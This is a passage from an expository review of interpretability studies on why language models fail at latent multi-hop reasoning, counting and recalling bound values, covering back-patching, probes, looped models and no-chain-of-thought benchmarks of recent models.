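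A search over hundreds of pairs could also find some right answers by luck. If each of 496 pairs independently had a 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer, the search would succeed on 63% of questions by luck alone. Luck probably explains much less than that, because neighbouring pairs give similar results and a random disturbance will seldom produce one particular name. At the final token, successes are also most common when a vector moves from an upper layer to a lower one, as the explanation predicts. Running the same search with vectors from unrelated questions would be a useful control.

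Even when back-patching genuinely fixes an answer, late resolution of the bridge may not have caused the error. On 33 to 65% of the failed questions, Patchscopes could already decode the correct answer at the final token. Back-patching that vector may simply help the model output an answer it had already computed, in which case the original error was a readout failure. The shares in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on how many failures come from late resolution that back-patching can fix.

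### Facts that work only as a first step

Researchers rarely know everything in a pretrained model's training text, which makes it hard to find out why an upper layer can't use a fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids this problem by studying an 8-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, such as "entity 5, relation 12, entity 80", for a total of 40,000.

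During training, the model saw every fact as a single-step question. It also saw 273,600 two-step questions that combined facts from 95% of the set, while the other 5% appeared only in single-step questions. The team then tested the model on four kinds of new two-step questions. In the test set names, I marks a fact the model had practised in two-step questions and O marks a fact it had seen only by itself.

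| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| OI | Seen only alone | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| IO | Practised | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 97% |
| OO | Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard model could use an unpractised fact as the first step but not as the second, even after 3.5 million training steps. It had learned these facts, since it answered single questions about them correctly.

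The logit lens showed where the two steps took place. The bridge entity was readable by layer 5 at the token for the first relation, and the final answer became readable in later layers at the token for the second relation.

The team then tested whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. In the book question, this would mean replacing the internal vector for Boyne that one of his books produces with the vector that another of his books produces. If the model still gives the right year, the two vectors are interchangeable. Early in training, the swap usually failed. Vectors from practised facts began to work at about the time the model learned the II questions, and vectors from unpractised facts began to work as accuracy on OI rose. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model was using it.

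This is why an unpractised first fact causes little trouble, because it eventually produces a bridge vector that the upper layers can use. An unpractised second fact causes trouble because of how the model learns single facts. When the question contains the entity, the lower layers retrieve the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. Training on single questions therefore puts no pressure on the upper layers to store the fact. On a two-step question, the bridge entity becomes available only around layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact.

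Two tests support this explanation. First, the team tried to predict the model's final vector from its layer-5 vector with a single matrix, W:

h_final ≈ W h₅

This worked almost perfectly for single-step questions, as expected if the upper layers only translate a finished answer into output form. It worked much less well for two-step questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation. Second, the team blocked the final token from reading the previous one in layers 6 to 8. This barely changed accuracy on single facts but reduced it almost to zero on two-step questions.

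"Chaining failure" is a more informative label for this than "missing computation in the upper layers", though both could apply. The model has the fact and computes the right bridge, but the layers that receive the bridge can't apply the fact to it. Training the model on more single-step questions would not fix that.

### Two repairs

The first repair trains the upper layers directly on the missing lookups. After standard training, the team took internal vectors for entities and relations from layer 5, fed them in pairs into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answers to the unpractised facts. They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's earlier abilities. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially, although the training included no two-step questions that used an unpractised fact. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the added training supplied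 only what the upper layers supposedly lacked.

The second repair changes the architecture to a *looped* model, in which the same layers run more than once. Here the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so any fact that the bottom layers learned was also stored in the top ones. Looping raised accuracy to 97% on IO and 84% on OO. An appendix gives lower figures for the looped model, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO, but both are still far above the standard model's score on OO.

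Sharing weights helps only if the bridge vector resembles the input that the bottom layers normally receive. The team measured the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's layer 5 vector and the vector that the same entity produces in layer 1 when the question names it. This similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

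Looping also helped on facts from Wikidata, a public database, written in ordinary language. Accuracy on OO was 66% with a GPT-2-style model and 62% with a Llama-style one. Depth still mattered, since a looped model with only four layers reached about 10% on OO with the invented facts.

### What a model has to see in training

The four-way test builds on work by Boshi Wang and colleagues, who trained small transformers on similar invented facts in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). In *grokking*, a model gets better at new questions long after it has memorised its training questions. Biran and colleagues say that these models developed a circuit like the one they traced in larger models, with one step following the other. The circuit also failed systematically on facts outside the two-step training set, according to *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining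 Exposure*. In the four-way test, an unpractised second fact caused most of the failures.

It also shows that the model memorised whole two-step questions before it generalised and learned to chain the steps. Early in training, it answered these questions without taking two steps, and the final answer became readable before the bridge entity had clearly formed.

The study of pretraining exposure tested the same issue in English. Its 100,000 invented people each had a birthday, university, employer and other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. Everyone appeared in ordinary biographies, but only some also appeared in two-step statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on two-step questions about three quarters of the people who had appeared in two-step statements.

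On the remaining quarter, the best mixture of training texts raised two-step accuracy to 76%. For people who had appeared only in biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% under all nine mixtures. Missing facts explain little of this difference, since the model trained on the best mixture correctly answered 82% of single-step questions about these people. A Llama-style model gave almost the same results.

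Accuracy also depended on how the text expressed the two steps. Sentences that left out the friend's name raised accuracy to 54%, and a more compact, database-like format raised it to 71%. Text that always named the friend left accuracy at 2%. These results fit the mechanism in the 8-layer model. If the text names the friend, the model can look up the birthday from the name in its lower layers, so the upper layers don't have to learn the lookup.

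The study can't show which of the two steps needs the practice. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so a question about an unexposed person involved two unpractised facts, like the OO questions. The improvement also did not extend to three-step chains, where accuracy stayed around 1 or 2% even for people in the exposed group.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found a similar limit in large pretrained models. The models failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but they could succeed when one was a real fact from pretraining. One possible reason is that the real facts had appeared in many more contexts during pretraining, including some that required them as part of a chain.

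How well models combine two facts also depends on the kind of bridge between them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models could combine about 80% of the fact pairs they knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. One possible explanation is that people often write about a country without naming it, which gives models practice at inferring it.

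### Answers without a visible bridge

Models do not always chain the two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity in Llama 3 3B on questions where the model had answered each step and the full question correctly. They used the logit lens to find the bridge's rank at each layer, then scored each question by the reciprocal of the best rank. A best rank of first scored 1, and a best rank of tenth scored 0.1.

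On 82% of questions, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the bridge was usually either nearly absent or clearly visible. When the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite almost always appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the processing *compositional* when the bridge appears and *direct* when it doesn't.

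The logit lens can miss information, so they also tested the difference by patching. They took a vector from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German, and copied it into a run in which the model was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. This made the model more likely to answer with the opposite of the first word in Spanish, so the vector must have carried the opposite itself and not just a finished German answer. Patching had clearly weaker effects on questions with no visible bridge.

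Which process the model uses seems to depend on how its input and output vectors are arranged. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single offset t that would lead from any input to its answer:

(input vector for the film) + t ≈ (output vector for the year)

They fitted a single offset, t, on 100 examples and measured how well it fitted others. Across 12 tasks, the bridge appeared less when the offset fitted better, and the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results. The model may not need an intermediate step for a task it can nearly solve with one offset.

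The r² fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick detected the bridge with a form of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. Even a good fit may be weak evidence that the offset finds the right answer. Years, for example, probably have similar output vectors, so a single shift could land near all of them without picking out the right one.

### Why a wrong answer need not be a broken chain

The visibility of the bridge correlated only weakly with accuracy, with an r² of 0.22 across tasks. A model can answer correctly through direct processing, and it can also represent the right bridge but still answer incorrectly. Biran and colleagues likewise found the bridge at the end of the first step in 41 to 78% of failed questions.

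When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all their tasks, the bridge appeared more clearly in correct answers than in wrong ones, but within individual tasks it was often clearly visible in wrong answers too. They attribute the pooled difference to the mix of tasks. If they are right, the difference isn't evidence that broken chains cause errors. For example, suppose a model often fails on films, where it rarely shows a bridge, and often succeeds on opposites, where it usually does. The pooled failures will show fewer bridges even if the bridge makes no difference within either task.

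If a model gives the wrong birth year and the director never appears in its middle layers, it may have gone directly from the film to a year without identifying the director first. Supplying the director's name internally should help if the model was using two steps and the first one failed, but it may do nothing if the model wouldn't use the name.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, produced both kinds of behaviour by changing the training data. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on arithmetic problems with up to five steps, in which each step uses the result of an earlier one. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model learned to work through them. Each result formed at the end of its step, and the next step used it in higher layers. The model solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step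 problems, although it was not trained on any that long.

When the steps appeared in varying orders, accuracy dropped and the model relied on a shortcut. For example, if m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m and b = z + 22, working step by step gives m = 11, z = 0 and b = 22. The shortcut combines the numbers using their visible signs, 16 − 5 + 11 + 22, and gets 44. It works as long as the problem never subtracts a variable. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading large models. A model that takes the shortcut never computes the intermediate value, although its error may look as if it computed the value and then lost it.

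### A sum that arrives after the check

The order of layers can also stop a model from using its own arithmetic to check a written solution. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to word problems and asked whether each was valid. One solution might contain the line "5 + 8 = 16" and conclude that Jane has 16 apples.

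All four models computed the sums with 100% accuracy when completing the equation themselves. They could often detect an error if the equation and the conclusion gave different numbers. But they struggled badly when the same wrong number appeared in both places. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only 12% of these cases correctly.

The models mainly checked whether the two numbers matched. In the middle layers, the team found *consistency heads*, attention heads that respond strongly when the digits of the two numbers agree. If both numbers are 16, these heads don't signal an error. Copying the activations of six of these heads from a prompt with mismatched numbers was enough to change the model's verdicts.

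A linear probe could read the correct sum only in layers above the one where this comparison happened, so the check could not use the sum even though the check ran at a later token. This is a chaining failure in which the first step is adding the numbers and the second is comparing the result with the one in the text.

To repair it, the team took the layer 22 vector at the first digit of the stated result and added it to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is predicting the second, so in this example the vector should contain the expected 3. The repair adds this information at the position where the text has a 6, early enough for the middle layers to compare the two. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

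This evidence is cleaner than the back-patching results in one respect, because the team used the same two layers for every prompt instead of searching for a pair that worked on each question. The model also had to accept the correct version of a solution and reject the wrong one, so a bias toward answering "invalid" should not have raised its score. But the models were small, and every problem involved adding two single-digit numbers.

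### What frontier models can do without writing

Most of these failures occur in models that are small or several years old. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on real facts without written reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT). One question is which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The questions have many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time.

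GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini's results are less certain because users can't fully turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may occasionally have reasoned without the service reporting it.

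These figures are raw accuracies, so they do not separate composition failures from missing facts. A related test comes closer to doing so. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, with 86% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7%. Naming an element from its number is easy as a separate question. The model seems to struggle here because the number becomes available only after it has recalled two facts and added them, as the late-resolution account predicts.

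Opus 4.5 also did far better when the prompt contained the facts. When Greenblatt gave it a table for each step and repeated the problem several times, it solved every two- and three-step question. The comparison is not exact, because looking something up in a table is easier than recalling it. But attention heads in many layers can read a table in the prompt, whereas a stored fact may be available only in certain layers.

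Running out of layers does not explain every failure. Adding filler to the prompt (the numbers from 1 to 300) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step problems and from 18% to 34% on three-step problems. (The scores reported earlier in this section include filler.) Filler lets the model compute at more positions in parallel, but it adds no layers. The model must therefore already have had enough layers to solve at least some of the problems it had been getting wrong.

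GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The service reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

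One set of prompts varies the length of the chain. The shortest version asks for the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Longer versions replace Belgrade's name with a description, the last national capital down a certain river, and then replace the river's name with a description too.

| Where the chain starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
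|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the fall from 62% to 20%. The extra step itself seems to cause it. But each row is a single prompt run 20 or 50 times, so the exact percentages may not hold for other chains of the same length.

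Broader tests also show a large jump. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes correctly 50% of the time without written reasoning. They estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives an estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a similar set of tasks, with clear gains on multi-step lookups. This estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly everything right on several of the tests. Both sets of tasks also include mathematics, coding and factual recall, so they do not measure chaining alone.

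Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, much like the looped model above. Subramani suspects that this helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, even though its total number of sequential operations is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI credits greater intelligence, not recurrence, but Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the model fits more lookups into one pass. The four-way experiment makes looping a plausible explanation, but it used an 8-layer model, and accuracy figures alone can't show which mechanism Astra uses.

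## Correct values that do not reach the output

Some of the errors on two-step questions that Biran and colleagues studied looked like readout failures. Counting is a simpler task for studying such failures because the answer is a single number and researchers can generate as many examples as they need.

A probe that decodes the right number may be detecting something that merely correlates with the answer, such as prompt length, or it may be decoding the answer at a token that cannot affect the output.

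### Letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the next token should be 3. This is harder than it looks because a model receives tokens and must have learned which letters each one contains. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, each with and without instruction tuning.

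The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the models did little better. Without instruction tuning, Qwen and Gemma answered 1 almost every time, while Llama gave each of the three answers about equally often. Most of the instruction-tuned versions alternated between 1 and 2, and accuracy was around 40%.

The team trained linear probes for each letter to predict how often it occurs in a word, and tested them on new words. At the word's last token, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

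These figures are not directly comparable with the models' 33%. The probes had to distinguish only zero and counts for which the team could find 1,000 words. Few words contain two q's, so a probe for q probably had to distinguish only zero from one, and guessing would be right half the time.

Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers to find where the models lose the correct count. They tracked the probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5 3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in its MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP produced nearly all the growth, about 7.5 points. The team concludes that these components suppress a correct count.

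The measurement cannot show this by itself. In earlier layers, before any number has a noticeable probability, the gap is close to zero. On wrong answers it must be positive by the end, because the model outputs its most likely token. The gap therefore has to grow whether or not the model ever worked out the right count. A model that never counted and answered 1 by default would produce a similar curve.

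Activation patching was inconclusive. The team changed the word or the letter in a prompt, then copied activations from the original prompt into the changed one. No attention head consistently carried the letter information to the end of the prompt. One late head in Qwen2.5 3B moved the scores away from the right answer by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. But these tests used only prompts on which the model already favoured the right count, and the team did not test whether removing the suspected components on failed prompts would produce the right count.

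The probes may also have read something simpler than a count. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) compared probes on 16 open models with predictors that use only a word's length, the set of letters in it and the letter in question. Length is a useful clue because long words repeat letters more often. On an ordinary selection of words, count probes did not clearly beat these predictors. The team could measure a separate count signal only when they chose words for which the predictors gave no information about the count. Models do seem to encode letter counts, but probe results on ordinary word lists exaggerate how well. Datta and colleagues left out control tasks because their probes were not trained on the test words. That prevents a probe from memorising the test words, but the probe can still use their length.

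Acharya and colleagues also tested whether models store letter information with a word or produce it in response to a question. They applied probes to the word's own tokens in a sentence with no question, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In every model, these tokens carried usable information about the word's first, last and most frequent letters, and about 70% of that information was already in the starting vectors.

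When the prompt asks a question about the word, a second signal appears at the answer position in late layers, and it is stronger in larger models. For the last letter, a probe on Qwen3 0.6B beat the shortcuts by 31 points at the word but only 26 at the answer position. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margin was 34 points at the word and 43 at the answer position. If counts behave like single letters, small models may lose part of the information between the word and the answer position, which would be closer to a chaining failure than to late suppression.

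### Ten apples

Venkatesh used a task that does not depend on spelling. In a typical prompt, "apple" appears ten times, separated by spaces, and the model has to count the occurrences. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B output 8, and Llama 3.2 3B outputs 14. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B correctly output 10. In the three models that fail, the logit lens shows that the wrong number settles as the top prediction 85 to 93% of the way through the layers, where an MLP raises it to that rank.

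Changing the format can fix this. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the words, Llama 3.2 3B answers 10. Its layer 26 MLP favours the wrong answer by 1.75 points when the words are separated only by spaces, but favours the right one by 2 to 4 points with any of the other separators. No separator helps the 1B model. The results for Qwen2.5 1.5B conflict. Commas restore the right answer in a table, but according to an appendix, no separator does.

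The output also depends on the kind of word repeated. Llama 3.2 1B outputs 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. Venkatesh concludes that lists of repeated words trigger the MLP, which overwrites a correct count.

The claim that the count is correct rests mainly on a probe, which predicts it almost perfectly from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B onwards. But Venkatesh trained this probe on only 13 prompts, one for each list length from 3 to 15. In these prompts, the number of apples equals the length of the list, which determines the position of the final token. The probe may therefore be reading position, which models track for many other purposes. The probe fails on the starting vectors, but it would fail there whether it reads count or position, because every prompt ends in the same token and these models add information about position only inside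 attention.

Another of Venkatesh's tests replaces one of the ten apples with "banana", so that the number of apples no longer matches the length of the list. All five models get the number of apples wrong, and Qwen2.5 3B still answers 10. So even a model that passes the original test may be reporting the length of the list.

Logit lens readings give a further reason for doubt. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top-ranked number on entry to layer 14, which contains the responsible MLP, is 12 for every list length tested from 7 to 15. For lists of eight or more words, the MLP changes this to 8. Venkatesh takes the constant 12 as evidence that the MLP responds to the format and does not count. For most of these lengths, the MLP also replaces one wrong number with another. For ten apples, 10 is among the top five candidates in the last layers but never ranks first. In Llama 3.2 3B, the top-ranked numbers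 on entry to layer 26 are much closer to the true counts, at 6, 8, 10, 10 and 10 for lists of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 12 words.

If an MLP is blocking a correct count, removing it should let the count reach the output. Venkatesh tried this on both Llama models, setting the MLP's output to zero or replacing it with an average from lists of different words.

| Words in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, layer 14 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer 26 MLP zeroed | 3B, layer 26 MLP averaged |
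|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The intact 1B model always answers 8, which is right only once. Removing the MLP makes that answer wrong too and corrects none of the others. The MLP therefore affects the output, but there is no evidence that it was blocking a correct count.

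In the 3B model, by contrast, zeroing the MLP moves the scores towards the right answer at every length, although the output is right only for lists of eight words. When the MLP's output is replaced with its average, the answer is right for three lengths and off by one for the other three. The average comes from lists on which this model answers 11, so it may bias the answers slightly towards 11. But the same average is used in every run, so it cannot make the answers rise from 8 to 14 as the list grows. The rest of the model must supply at least a rough length in a form that the output can use.

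### Larger models and the output matrix

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on lists of 3 to 15 different words. Some mistakes were very regular. Qwen2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12.

When a model was wrong, a probe recovered the true list length 85 to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. This comparison is more informative than the share of lists where the probe is right and the model is wrong. Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on 29.6% of the lists and its probe was right on 92.3%, so that share would be 0.296 × 0.923, or about 27%, even if the two were independent. The actual share was 25%. Position may still explain the probe's success, since most of these common words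 are probably single tokens.

The team also multiplied the output of a late MLP by −0.5, which halves its effect and reverses it. Two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B all tend to give an even number for lists of odd length, but the intervention fixed 20 to 25% of these failures in Qwen and only 5.5% in Gemma. In Qwen it fixed 84 answers and broke 182, so the MLP evidently contributes to many right answers too. Asking for a numbered list of the items before the total worked far better, raising accuracy to between 97 and 100% in the three models tested this way. This shows that the models can count in writing, but not that they had a usable count when they answered immediately.

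Another possible obstacle is the way the model stores the count. Suppose the final vector is h = h₀ + c·d, where c is the count and d is the direction that encodes it. The score of a digit with output vector u is then

u·h = u·h₀ + c(u·d)

If d is perpendicular to every digit's output vector u, then u·d is always zero and the count does not affect the scores, no matter how accurately a probe can read it.

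*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) found that the count direction in Qwen3 8B is nearly orthogonal to the digits' output vectors, with cosines of at most 0.032. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the count direction is about as unrelated to the digits as a random one. However, the probes measure the count at the words being counted, while the output depends on the last token, and later layers could in principle convert the count into another form before it reaches the output.

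Garcia then retrained only the output vectors of the digits 1 to 9. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among these digits, but fell from 7.2% to zero when it could write freely. Nine output vectors trained on labelled examples are in effect another linear probe, so the improvement shows that the final vector contains information about the count, but not that the original model was close to outputting it. Training small changes to the attention layers gave 83% accuracy in free writing. This suggests that much of the fault lies before the output matrix, though Garcia trained 7.7 million parameters, so the model may have learned some counting it could not do before.

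### A value bound to a name

In the task used by Karim and colleagues, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1, adds filler, assigns "banana" to KEY2, adds more filler and asks for KEY1. The task requires no counting. In the main tests, the filler also contains the competing word 12 times. The values come from a set C of about 50 words, so a random guess from C is right about 2% of the time.

Two quantities distinguish the ways a model can fail. Let z(x) be the score of token x and v* the correct value.

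GateGap = (highest z in C) − (highest z outside C)

ValueGap = z(v*) − (highest z among the other values in C)

If GateGap is negative, the model outputs something that is not a possible value. If GateGap is positive but ValueGap is negative, it outputs the wrong value. The answer is right only when both are positive, as these invented scores illustrate.

| Score of "apple" | Score of "banana" | Score of a comma | GateGap | ValueGap | Output |
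|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | apple |
| 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 | −2 | banana |
| 9 | 7 | 10 | −1 | 2 | comma |

Qwen2.5 3B showed a real failure much like the comma case. In a version with only one key and 128 copies of a single filler token, it ranked the right value above all the other values in 99.6% of trials but output it in only 6.5%. Restricting the output to the set of possible values would fix almost all of these errors.

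Karim and colleagues focus on wrong values and report that these make up 65 to 100% of errors in the two-key task. But their results include a lower figure, 60% for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, and the 100% comes from Gemma 2 2B, which made only about four errors in 800 trials. The share also depends on the filler. When the filler was long stretches of a single repeated token, almost none of Qwen's errors were wrong values.

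When Qwen2.5 3B gave a wrong value, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one in 74% of trials with 256 tokens of filler in each stretch, and in 39% with 512 tokens. On a harder task, in which one key takes several values in turn and the question asks for the first, the figures were 35% and 12%. All four figures are above chance, but only the first is above 50%.

The 74% also falls to 8% at the middle layer, so the value becomes readable only late. The last layer's vector directly determines the scores, so the probe may be finding a value that nearly got the top score. The effect of distance fits this, since the correct value scored about 2 points below its strongest rival on average with 256 tokens of filler and about 7 points below with 512, where the probe did worse. On this reading, the errors would be interference, with some real support for "apple" but more for "banana".

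Patching partly supports this. The team copied activations from runs with random filler into runs whose filler repeated the competing value. Copying the output of some late attention layers moved the scores back towards the correct value in all three models tested. Copying the last MLP's output moved them further from it in Qwen and Gemma, but slightly closer in Llama.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 trials. But the restatements put the answer close to the question, and Qwen was already right 99.9% of the time when the filler stretches were only 128 tokens long. The improvement therefore shows only that the model can copy a recent value, and doesn't show that it could have used the distant one. The team designed controls that restate an irrelevant or a wrong value, but reported no results for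 them.

### Right steps, wrong total

Karim and colleagues also describe a case where the value can be read without a probe, because the model writes it down. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model lists the letters one by one and keeps a running count. It answers 3 when the trace is short, but 6 when the trace has length 20 and 8 when it has length 30, even though the steps are right.

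Karim and colleagues attribute the 6 to a count over the whole trace and the 8 to a count over its most recent part. "Strawberry" has three r's, so two passes through it would contain six, which fits the first explanation. The model would then have counted correctly but over the wrong stretch of text. Forcing the final number to match the count for the word necessarily gives 3. Karim and colleagues do not name the model, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement.

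### Reading the wrong slot

A correct answer can be easy to decode from a very small model even if the model has never learned to use it. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, trained transformers with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on a world of two objects, one on the left and one on the right. Each object has one of four colours and one of four shapes, which gives 256 combinations, few enough to test them all. The models learned to answer questions about both objects' colours and the left object's shape. Questions about the right object's shape appeared only in the test.

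In two versions, the model received the objects' properties as a simple code. These models named the shape of the object on the right 18% and 22% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, although a probe at the final token recovered it 95% of the time. When the two shapes differed, the models gave the shape of the object on the left in 71% and 87% of cases.

Changing the inputs confirmed the mistake. Giving the object on the right a new shape hardly affected the answer, but when the object on the left got a new shape, the models usually gave that shape as the answer. On the question about the left shape, which the models had been trained on, their answer matched the left object every time.

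The probe's success is unsurprising, because Ootani added the coded description of both objects to every token, including the last. The models did not have to compute the right-hand object's shape, and no late layer had to suppress it. They had learned to answer shape questions from the left-hand object, which always worked in training. When the description was in words, attention had to carry the information to the final token, and a probe on that token found the right-hand object's shape only 28% of the time, barely better than guessing.

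### Which values the models could have used

In letter counting, word counting and recall across filler, a probe finds the right value but the model outputs a different one, and late layers seem to promote the wrong answer. In counting, the wrong answer is often a default that hardly depends on the input, such as 1 in Qwen's letter counts or 8 in Llama 3.2 1B. In recall, it is usually another value from the prompt, which the filler strengthens by repeating it. A fix for counting would therefore have to weaken the default, while a fix for recall would have to help the model match values to their keys.

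The clearest examples of unused correct values come from recall trials where the right word scored higher than every other candidate but lower than a token that was not an answer. Among the counting errors, Llama 3.2 3B is the clearest example. Replacing one MLP's output with an average brought every answer to within one of the correct count, even though the replacement added no information about the list's length. When the model recalls the wrong value, the probe and patching results suggest that the right one often reaches the last layer, at least over moderate distances.

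The case is weakest for letter counting and for Llama 3.2 1B, where no intervention has turned wrong answers into right ones. A fair test for letter counting would replace the last MLP's output in Qwen2.5 3B with its average over many words. That average would still push the answer towards 1, so the test would also need to subtract a fixed amount from the score of 1 on every prompt. If the answers then followed the number of letters in new words, the model had a count that its default answer was hiding. If they stayed close to chance, the late layers had little correct information to suppress.

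## Choosing and ordering steps in written reasoning

If a model writes "The author is John Boyne" before giving a birth year, chaining failures within a pass become much less likely, because the name is available to the next pass from its lowest layers. But the model must then repeatedly choose what to write next, and it can choose badly even if it can carry out every step. Chu and colleagues found such cases, in which the steps were sound but the answer was wrong.

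A badly chosen step is often a gating failure, because the model can do the step needed next but does something else. Unlike a gating failure within a single forward pass, this one is visible in the written reasoning.

### Which quantity to compute next

Choosing an order is harder when a problem states its facts out of order. To study this, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented school math problems. Each problem describes up to 20 or 28 quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio, in random order, and many of them depend on others. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. The training solutions compute only what the question needs. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the solution computes X, then Y, and skips E.

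The trained model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never computed a quantity it didn't need, so it must have determined what to skip without writing anything down. To find out when, the team trained probes to predict whether the answer requires each quantity and whether that quantity is ready to compute, meaning that the solution has already computed everything it depends on. They added the quantity's name to the end of the text and read the last layer's vector there. The readiness probe was right about 99% of the time. By the end of the question, before the model wrote the first step, a probe could also predict which quantities the answer required.

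The team then looked at wrong solutions to problems longer than any in training. For the first quantity that the model computed wrongly, they checked the probe's reading at the end of the previous sentence. In 23 to 43% of these cases, the probe classified the quantity as ready when it was not, so the false signal was present before the model wrote the faulty step.

Needless steps were often detectable even earlier. When the team replaced the original question with another about the same quantities, the model sometimes reached the right answer but computed a quantity it didn't need. In 51 to 84% of these cases, depending on the test, the probe had marked that quantity as required before the model wrote its first step.

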